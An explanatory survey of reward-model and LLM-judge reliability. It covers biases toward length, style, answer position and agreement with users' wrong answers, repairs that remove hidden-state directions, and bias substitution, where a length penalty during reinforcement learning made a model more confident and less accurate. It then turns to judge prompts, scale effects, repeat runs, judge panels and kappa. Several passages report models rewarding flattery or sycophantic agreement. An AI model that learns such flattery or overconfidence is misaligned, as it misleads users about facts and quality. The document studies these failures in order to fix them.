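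To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, the researchers took questions that each model got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user to the prompt ("I think the answer is..."). When the models scored the options again, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the user's wrong answer 24% of the time, AllenAI-Llama-8B 58% and DeBERTa 63%. AllenAI-Llama-8B scores about 80% on RewardBench 2, so a good benchmark result doesn't rule out this bias.

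The order of two competing answers hardly affects a scalar reward model, but the order of options listed in the prompt can. When a sentence listed four possible answers to a maths question, accuracy differed by 4 points for the best model and 37 for the worst, depending on whether the correct option came first or last. DeBERTa was more accurate when it came last, while the newer models were more accurate when it came first. The differences were much smaller on MMLU, at 2 to 3 points for the newer models.

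### Familiar writing styles

Writing style is harder to isolate, because nobody can be sure that rewriting an answer "in the style of Qwen" changes nothing else. Fein and colleagues measured it indirectly. They took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and calculated each answer's probability under ten other language models. In this sense, an answer is written in Qwen2.5-7B's style if it is much more probable under that model than under the other nine. They then correlated this measure with the reward.

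The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings. But all five reward models gave higher scores to text in the style of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and DeBERTa gave lower scores to text in the style of Gemma-2-9B (−0.23). A preference for text from related models doesn't explain the pattern well, since Skywork-Qwen-8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3-8B, the model it is based on. The test also didn't control for quality. Text that Qwen2.5-7B assigns high probability may be better on average, so this is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests give.

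### Projecting a bias out of the hidden state

Fein and colleagues' repair changes the hidden state before the reward model's weights turn it into a score. To correct for length, they ran many long and short versions of the same solutions through the reward model and recorded the hidden state at the end of each. They averaged the hidden states for the long versions, averaged those for the short versions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$ along which the hidden state moves as answers get longer. The repair removes whatever part of a new hidden state $h$ lies along that direction:

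$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The score is $w \cdot h$, so the repaired score is the old score minus $(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. Suppose a short solution measures 1 along the length direction ($p \cdot h = 1$) and scores 2.0, while its long version measures 3 and scores 1.0. If the weights contribute −0.5 per unit of length ($w \cdot p = -0.5$), the repair adds 0.5 to the short solution's score and 1.5 to the long one's, so both score 2.5. The method needs no retraining, and a few hundred examples can be enough to find the length direction.

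The repairs came closest to removing the penalty for hedging a correct answer, which fell from an average of 22.6 points to between −3.6 and 1.8, depending on the model. Length bias shrank in all five models, though only slightly in Skywork-Llama-8B. The repairs only partly removed order effects. The spread in DeBERTa's maths accuracy across positions A to D fell from 27.7 points to 4.3, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 7.7. With all the repairs applied, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

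The practical benefit was smaller than these figures suggest. When the reward models each picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, the length repair raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four changed by 0.2 points or less, because length had hardly affected their choices among those candidates.

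The repair can also remove useful information. In another test, each answer ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence, and a good reward model should prefer "high" only on correct answers. The repair raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, whose label preferences had already tracked correctness to some extent.

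The tendency to agree with the user was hard to repair. After the repair, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted a user's wrong answer on BigBench 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it got wrong by itself, it also accepted a user's correct answer less often, 16.8% of the time instead of 57.0%. On maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted wrong suggestions more often after the repair.

A check on the hidden states suggests why. In the newer models, a simple classifier could tell long solutions from short ones almost perfectly, and removing one direction usually eliminated most of that ability. The classifier could barely tell agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, so there was no separate "bad agreement" direction to remove. Fein and colleagues also class writing style as resistant to this method, since no single direction captured it.

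### Values inherited from the base model

A developer might think to test whether a reward model favours length or hedging, but reward models also inherit unintended preferences from the language models they are built from.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, some built from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma. They wrote 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half asking about good things and half about bad. For each prompt, they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They then checked how each model ranked the words on a list that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual achievement (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion covers relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

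On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which psychologists count as medium-sized. Both groups still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

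Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer to such a prompt, so preferring one isn't an error in the way that preferring a padded solution is. But the score is supposed to reflect the people who supplied the preferences, and part of it came from the choice of base model. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to these words, even before the models are trained to follow instructions.

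To see whether preference data can override it, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. On about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed over the first few thousand training steps, then levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed.

They repeated the training on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the gap shrank with more data and was mostly gone at around 100,000 pairs. That amount isn't always enough. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. An outside pair of Llama and Gemma reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000, but their training method deliberately preserved much of the original language model and may have preserved its leanings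 too.

Reward models don't usually score one-word answers, and these experiments don't show how much the bias affects the score of a full paragraph. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in high-scoring answers of two and nine tokens.

### When one repair feeds another bias

After a bias is removed from a reward model, training still pushes a language model towards high-scoring answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that this pressure can then increase a different feature of the answers. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, minus a penalty for length. The strongest penalty subtracted 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens.

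| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty worked as intended and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU, but the model became more confident and much less accurate when it had to supply a fact itself. A developer who checked only the first two results would have missed this. Hedges add words, and reward models tend to score them low anyway, so training with the penalty rewarded dropping them for two reasons. That explains the increased confidence better than the lost accuracy, some of which may have come from giving the model less room to work towards an answer. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

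A length penalty could also encourage other features, such as flattery. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't. In the training experiment, however, flattery didn't change measurably.

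Ordinary benchmarks can't detect this kind of substitution, because they score a fixed set of answers and training leads the language model to produce answers outside that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the problem can't be solved within the benchmark. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, repair and benchmark results, and differ only in the starting language model. After training, the first case fully succeeds, the second improves but gains a new bias, the third replaces one bias with another without improving, and the fourth gets worse because the repair overcorrected. Even a benchmark that measured answer quality perfectly would give all four the same result.

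The same authors re-tested a length correction that Zeyu Huang and colleagues published in 2025, which estimates how much of the reward depends on length and subtracts that amount. Across a pool of answers to many prompts, the correction cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, with most of the reward models now favouring short answers. On maths problems, AllenAI-Llama-8B's best-of-64 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with the correction.

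Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published repairs, including Fein and colleagues' own, and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend that developers use the repaired reward model to select answers or train a model, starting from at least two different language models, and then measure length, confidence and flattery in the results as well as correctness.

### What newer repairs achieve

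RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2025, tests how much style affects a reward model's scores. It includes each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. In Easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in Normal pairs the styles match, and in Hard pairs the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three.

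Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, repaired a reward model by changing its training data. They estimated how each preference pair in the data affected performance on RM-Bench, gave helpful pairs more weight and harmful ones less, and retrained the model. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjusted a reward model without retraining it. They found the neurons whose activity tracked five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixed those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their typical values. For comparison, they tried a plain length penalty and Huang's correction on the same reward model, FsfairX.

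| Reward model and repair | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted data | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| FsfairX, no repair | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX, Huang's correction | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX, fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

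Reweighting raised accuracy on Hard pairs by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy pairs by 14.0. Accuracy on Normal pairs, where style gives no clue, hardly changed, so the reward model had become less sensitive to style but no better at recognising a correct answer. Huang's correction overcorrected FsfairX, which then did better when the correct answer was the plainer one. Fixing neurons avoided the trade-off on FsfairX mainly because it changed very little, though language models trained on the resulting preferences improved slightly on most measures.

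Larger gains appear on benchmarks that consist mostly of misleading cases. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the final list of weights. It prepares a separate correction for each of several features, then chooses which to apply to a new dataset by checking which features affect the scores there. Across five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which style conflicts with the human choice, it rose from 32.8%, well below chance, to 50.8%, which is about chance. Neither test contains pairs in which style favours the correct answer, so neither can show a loss like the one on RM-Bench's Easy pairs.

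Developers can also retrain a reward model on examples of the bias. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that searches for such biases automatically. The method found six, and further training to counter them improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks while largely preserving their general accuracy.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) make the reward readable. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model grades each answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the grades. They set the initial weights by fitting them to a language model's rankings of answers. When Gemma 3 12B ranked the answers, the weight on flattery was positive, although the constitution discourages flattery.

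In an ordinary reward model, that incentive would be hidden among billions of parameters. Here the researchers could see it and turn it into a penalty. After training on the changed reward, models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it. The method can't adjust a behaviour that is missing from the list, and Gaebler and colleagues warn that training could strengthen such behaviours instead.

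### When length is real evidence

One objection to all these repairs is that longer answers are often better. A fuller explanation may cover a case that a short one misses, and people who choose it aren't making a mistake. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that people chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across public preference datasets. Training a reward model to disregard length entirely would therefore discard some evidence of quality.

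A correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length does not by itself show a bias towards length. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model chose among five answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated with length at 0.31. It picked the longest answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random picking. These figures are equally consistent with a mild bias towards length and with a reward model that correctly scores the longest answer highest when it is the best.

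Separating a reward model's preference for a feature from its preference for quality requires human judgments on answers that differ only in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models scored the same pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions (a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices), while a reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36).

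The evidence of bias varied across the five features. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for lists. People share the models' strong preference for lists, so that preference doesn't by itself show a bias. For length, the reward models chose the wordier version about 60% of the time and often disagreed with people. Because the rewriting added words without adding information, this shows a bias towards padding, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary preference for longer answers is justified. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, but average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

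Whether removing a style preference helps depends on how often the preferred style accompanies the wrong answer. If the more elaborate answer is correct in 60% of the pairs where styles differ, the original Gemma model in the table would get 0.6 × 87.6 + 0.4 × 42.4, or 69.5%, of these pairs right, and the reweighted model 66.8%. If the elaborate answer is correct in only 40%, the original gets 60.5% and the reweighted model 63.4%. A developer ranking a fixed set of ordinary answers might reasonably leave the preference in.

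During training, by contrast, the language model can write longer answers whenever that raises its reward. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on scores from a Mistral-based reward model, both before and after they repaired it. With the original scores, the average answer grew from 274 words to 331, while its quality, as graded by Claude Sonnet 5 on a ten-point scale, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. With the repaired scores, answers averaged 285 words and quality reached 4.53. A second language model also wrote shorter answers after the repair, with no change in quality. The main results don't include stated confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under Lamparth and colleagues' length penalty.

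## How a prompted language model grades answers

To change what a reward model favours, developers have to retrain it or alter its internal numbers. To change what a prompted judge looks for, they edit its instructions, although the judge may not follow them fully. In one grading call, software sends the judge a text and gets back a text that contains a verdict. For the two explanations of the blue sky, the software could send this:

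> Compare two answers to the question below. Truth matters most, and a false claim outweighs any strength. After that, consider how easily a ten-year-old could follow the answer. Ignore length and friendliness.
>
> Question: Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue.
>
> Reference: Air scatters blue light more than red light. The sky does not get its colour from the sea.
>
> Answer A: Sunlight is a mix of all the colours. [...]
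>
> Answer B: Great question! Sunlight is secretly a rainbow. [...]
>
> Check both answers against the reference and compare them in two or three sentences. Then write one last line that reads "Verdict: A", "Verdict: B" or "Verdict: tie".

The opening paragraph is the instruction, and it includes a short rubric, which states what counts as good and how much. A pointwise version would contain only one answer and end with a request for a score. The rubric and the reference are optional. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) starts from a prompt with just the question and two answers, and treats a reference, a rubric and worked examples of past verdicts as possible additions. Additions cost money because providers charge for the text a model reads. Adding three worked examples made each of Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 calls four times as expensive.

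The prompt asks for reasons before a verdict because a language model writes one token at a time, so an explanation written after the verdict can't change it. In Zheng and colleagues' maths trials, reasoning step by step cut the number of wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted from 14 in 20 to 6 in 20, though giving it a reference solution helped more.

A script then searches the reply for the verdict, but this step can fail. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of one judge's free-text replies. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a very small allowance for reasoning, sometimes repeated itself until it hit the length limit and never reached its last line. Forcing the reply into a fixed structure, with a field that accepts only "A", "B" or "tie", removed nearly all the failures. Whoever runs the comparison must decide how to count any that remain.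 *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) follows earlier work in recording an unreadable score as the lowest one, so the answer gets a bad grade because of the judge's formatting error.

Some researchers use the probabilities the judge assigns to each possible score instead of its written verdict. If the probabilities are 0.5 for a 7, 0.3 for a 6 and 0.2 for a 5, the weighted average is 6.3. This gives finer scores, but the probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

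The exact wording of the grading prompt can also change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times on ten pairs of answers with two judges. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair, the two prompts produced different majority verdicts.

### Scales, choices and checklists

The last line of the prompt determines what kind of verdict the judge gives. With a numerical scale, the judge gives each answer its own grade. A forced choice between A and B produces a winner even when the answers are equally good. Adding a tie option fixes this only if the judge uses it, and some judges call ties more readily than others. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, pairs of judges gave the same verdict 66% to 76% of the time, and 82% to 91% of the time when neither judge called a tie. Part of that increase is automatic, because excluding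 ties removes many close cases and leaves only two possible verdicts.

With a checklist, the model answers several smaller questions instead of giving an overall impression. For the question about the blue sky, these could be whether every claim is true, whether the answer explains why the sky is blue rather than red, and whether a ten-year-old could follow it. Answer A passes all three and B fails the first. If somebody adds "Is the tone friendly?", B gains a point, A doesn't, and they tie at three out of four. The author of the checklist therefore has to decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to tone.

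In *PublicAgent* (2025), the judge picks the better data-analysis report on each of four criteria and then overall. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the results for each criterion show where one system beats another.

### Attractive features that change the verdict

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether pairwise or pointwise judges are easier to distract. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate, or more polite and agreeable. That model was told not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. The judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons and 9% of pointwise ones, with little difference between the three kinds of rewriting.

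Some of those flips may be reasonable, because a reader could prefer a clearer or more confident answer to an open question. A second test avoids this problem. The researchers wrote prompts with three formatting rules each, generated answers, and used a program to confirm that the answers obeyed all three. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Flipped verdicts, pairwise | Flipped verdicts, pointwise | Ties on equal answers, pairwise | Ties on equal answers, pointwise |
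|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

The pairwise judges almost never called a tie, although the prompt allowed it. More seriously, the two large judges often chose a confident-sounding answer that broke one or two of the formatting rules over an answer that broke none. When these two judges scored each answer separately, they still rated the better one higher about as often as before.

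A likely explanation is that a pairwise judge's verdict depends on the differences between two answers, and equally good answers may differ only in style. A pointwise judge scores each answer alone, often on a scale too coarse to register a change of tone or a small real improvement. The gap may be larger or smaller for current judges, because Tripathi and colleagues tested four open models from 2024, excluded OpenAI's models, and left for later work judges that write an explanation before giving a verdict.

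### Bunched scores and unstable scales

Pointwise judges use little of the scale they are given. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini graded its own answers from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5, though many of those answers may have deserved it. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, avoided this ambiguity by selecting 232 submissions to a machine-learning conference so that the human reviewers' scores were spread from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini rated each abstract on the same scale and placed 97% of them between 6 and 8. The highest rating was shared by 87 papers, so the ratings couldn't identify a top twenty.

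The ratings still put the papers in a sensible order. Their correlation with the human scores was 0.42, compared with 0.41 for a ranking built from 1,160 pairwise comparisons. But they worked poorly with a fixed pass mark. When the mark was 6, the model rejected only 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. On the full set of 11,513 submissions, Huang and Zhou adjusted the mark so that the model rejected the same share of papers as the reviewers. The direct ratings then matched the reviewers' decisions slightly better than the pairwise ranking did, though agreement was still poor.

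Scores also depend on the rating scale given in the prompt. Kim and colleagues kept the answers, criteria and judge the same, changed only the scale, and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. After conversion, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those given on the 0-to-5 scale. Ordinary variation between runs probably explains some of these differences, but it can't explain the most extreme case, in which the judge gave 58.5% of the answers a 7.0 on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. It seems to have treated the round number as a top mark, although 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100.

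Developers have no good reason to use that scale, but the remedy is useful on ordinary scales too. Kim and colleagues added an instruction to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer. On maths problems, this reduced the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points from the 0-to-5 result from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended prompts, where it is harder to say what deserves full marks, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%.

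More ordinary changes to the scale also matter. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models from 2026 rate texts for sentiment, toxicity and political leaning. They changed one feature of the scale at a time, such as the number of points or whether it included negative numbers. On average, this shifted a text's score by a tenth of the range, and about 20% of texts moved between the low, middle and high thirds. A detailed rubric didn't reduce the effect. A rubric can describe what to look for without specifying which number a given level of quality should get, so an average of 8.1 from one study isn't comparable with an 8.1 from another that used a different scale.

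### Repeating the same comparison

In Yagubyan's experiment, an average of 13.6% of runs went against the judge's majority verdict, and these runs were concentrated in a minority of questions. For each judge, more than 20% of runs disagreed with the majority on 8 of the 29 questions. On one reasoning question, the most common verdict was a tie, which came up in only 44% of runs.

On many of the unstable questions, the two answers had almost the same average score. Those averages came from 50 scores per answer, so they don't show that single scores are steadier than single choices. Pointwise grading can show that two answers are close only when many scores are averaged, because one score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way, far more than the typical gap between answers. If two answers truly differ by 0.3 points, scoring each once would put them in the wrong order about 36%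 of the time, leaving ties aside.

Yagubyan then calculated how often a smaller number of runs would give the same majority as all 50. A single run did so 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% took 3 runs on average, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 runs, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%.

Close questions take many runs to settle. If a judge picks A in 90% of runs, a majority of three runs picks A 97% of the time. If it picks A in 55% of runs, a majority picks A 57% of the time with three runs, 63% with eleven and 76% with fifty-one. In such a case, recording a tie makes more sense than adding runs.

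A cheaper way to reduce the variation is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Yagubyan's main runs used the default of 1. At 0, where the model should always pick the likeliest next token, the minority share fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that twelve judges at temperature 0 agreed with themselves at least 95.5% of the time over five runs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts over 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

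Ayyagari ran four newer judges ten times each at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on 0.13% of verdicts, and two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 differed on 5% to 10% of verdicts, depending on the benchmark. These figures aren't directly comparable with Yagubyan's, because Ayyagari compares pairs of runs, while Yagubyan counts runs that go against the majority. Comparing pairs gives higher numbers for the same judge: if 10% of runs go against the majority, two runs picked at random differ 18% of the time. The remaining variation probably comes from the servers, where tiny rounding differences depend on which other requests a chip is processing and can change a close verdict.

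Whether this matters depends on how the verdicts are used. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs. With the Sonnet judges, one of those groups changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that inconsistent verdicts occur mostly between texts of similar quality, where a mistake has little effect on the overall ranking. Repeats are therefore most useful when someone will act on a single verdict or must choose between two closely matched models. Ayyagari recommends at least five repeats for any published leaderboard.

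### Panels of judges

Repeating a call can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. A panel uses several models in the hope that their mistakes differ. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored each diagnosis separately, with the identity of the system that wrote it hidden, and the researchers averaged the three scores. They compared the averages with 300 scores from panels of medical experts, found the models consistently stricter than the experts, and adjusted for the difference.

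*Who can we trust?* (2026) criticizes averaging for giving every judge the same weight, since some judges are much noisier than others. When the verdicts are choices rather than scores, the usual alternative is a majority vote. For database code, *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts an answer only if every judge approves it. This rule suits cases where accepting a bad answer is worse than rejecting a good one.

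Panels add less information than their size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. If $k$ judges make errors with an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

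The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five were equivalent to 1.96, and by this formula adding more similar judges could never raise the total above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli also got about two effective votes on pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, so the result isn't limited to questions about sentences.

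In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 models again amounted to about two votes by this measure. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with weaker ones that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

A developer who already knows which judge is best for a task may do as well with that judge alone as with a panel, but identifying the best judge requires answers that people have already graded. Without them, a panel's main use is to show where the judges disagree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) recommends three or four models from different families and treats a split vote as a sign of doubt. Agreement is weaker evidence, since Kohli's nine judges were still wrong on about 9% of the questions when they were unanimous.

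### Choosing a form of grading

Some forms of grading need far more judge calls than others. The table gives the number needed to compare ten models on 500 prompts. The pairwise rows count each comparison twice, once for each order of the answers, because many judges favour one position.

| Form of grading | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, one run | 5,000 |
| Pointwise, average of five runs | 25,000 |
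| Pairwise, each model against one outside reference model | 10,000 |
| Pairwise, every model against every other | 45,000 |
| Pairwise, every model against every other, panel of three judges | 135,000 |

Pairwise calls are also longer, since each contains two answers. A checklist adds no calls if the judge checks every item in one reply, but it multiplies the number of calls if each item gets its own.

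Pointwise grading is the better choice when there are many models, or when an answer has to meet a fixed standard. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the example of marking a student's solution, where the judge awards partial credit against a reference answer without comparing two solutions. Because pointwise grading needs fewer calls than pairwise comparison, the judge can rate each answer several times. When Huang and Zhou averaged five ratings per paper, using as many calls as their pairwise ranking, the correlation with human scores rose to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for pairwise ranking. That result comes from one small model, and the best method changed when they tested two other models.

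Pairwise grading works well for choosing between two candidates, such as the new and old versions of a model, where 500 prompts take only 1,000 calls. It is also useful when nobody can define what a score of 7 should mean. The prompt should allow a tie, and a developer should check whether a narrow win comes from tone alone. When the requirements can be listed, as with formatting rules or software specifications, a checklist is usually the better choice with either form of grading.

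Yagubyan suggests running the judge 5 to 10 times on every comparison, then 20 to 50 times on those that remain close. If 28% of 500 comparisons are unstable, running each comparison five times and each unstable one twenty more times takes 5,300 calls, compared with 12,500 for running them all 25 times.

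## How a judge is checked against people

Extra runs and extra judges make a verdict steadier, but they don't show whether people would agree with it. To check that, developers have people grade a sample of the same answers and measure how often the judge gives the same verdict. This share, called raw agreement, can overstate how well the judge matches people, because two graders who never read the answers would also agree some of the time.

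### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, removes the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each grader kept the same mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

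Suppose a judge and a person compare 100 pairs of answers. Each picks the first answer 50 times, and they agree on 80 pairs. By chance, they would both pick the first answer 25% of the time and both pick the second 25% of the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Now suppose they mark 100 single answers as acceptable or not, and each accepts 90. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so the same 80% raw agreement gives a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

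Lopsided verdicts become more common as models make fewer errors. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether models had accurately described the data-analysis code they wrote. An author graded 105 of the same responses and agreed with the judge on 102 (97%). But the judge had called every description accurate, so it missed all three that weren't. The agreement expected by chance was also 97%, so kappa was 0.

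The same judge had reached a kappa of at least 0.8 in all 20 checks on responses from earlier models. The zero may therefore be due more to the sample than to the judge. The sample contained only three faults, and a judge that normally catches half of all faults would miss all three one time in eight.

Because of this problem, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of kappa. With two possible labels, PABAK fixes chance agreement at 50%, while AC1's estimate of it is low when one label dominates. In Zhang and Coston's 105 responses, the judge passed all 102 accurate descriptions but caught none of the 3 inaccurate ones. PABAK would still be 0.94 and AC1 0.97, so it is more informative to report the two counts separately.

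The order of the answers in a test can also force kappa to zero. RewardBench's standard loader for prompted judges puts the better answer first in every pair, so the right verdict is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of 0. When Norman and colleagues shuffled the order, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues tested 21 prompted judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons labelled with human preferences, 350 JudgeBench pairs labelled for correctness, and 2,981 RewardBench pairs. All judges ran at temperature 0 with the same comparison prompt. The researchers switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so some judges might do better in normal use.

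The table shows eight of the 21. Repeatability is the agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench, where 1 is perfect. To measure position bias, the researchers showed each pair in both orders and recorded how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%.

| Judge | MT-Bench raw agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Repeatability | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
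| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.977 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.958 | 0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.916 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.954 | 0.057 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.932 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.988 | 0.125 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.888 | 0.020 |
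| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.992 | 0.192 |

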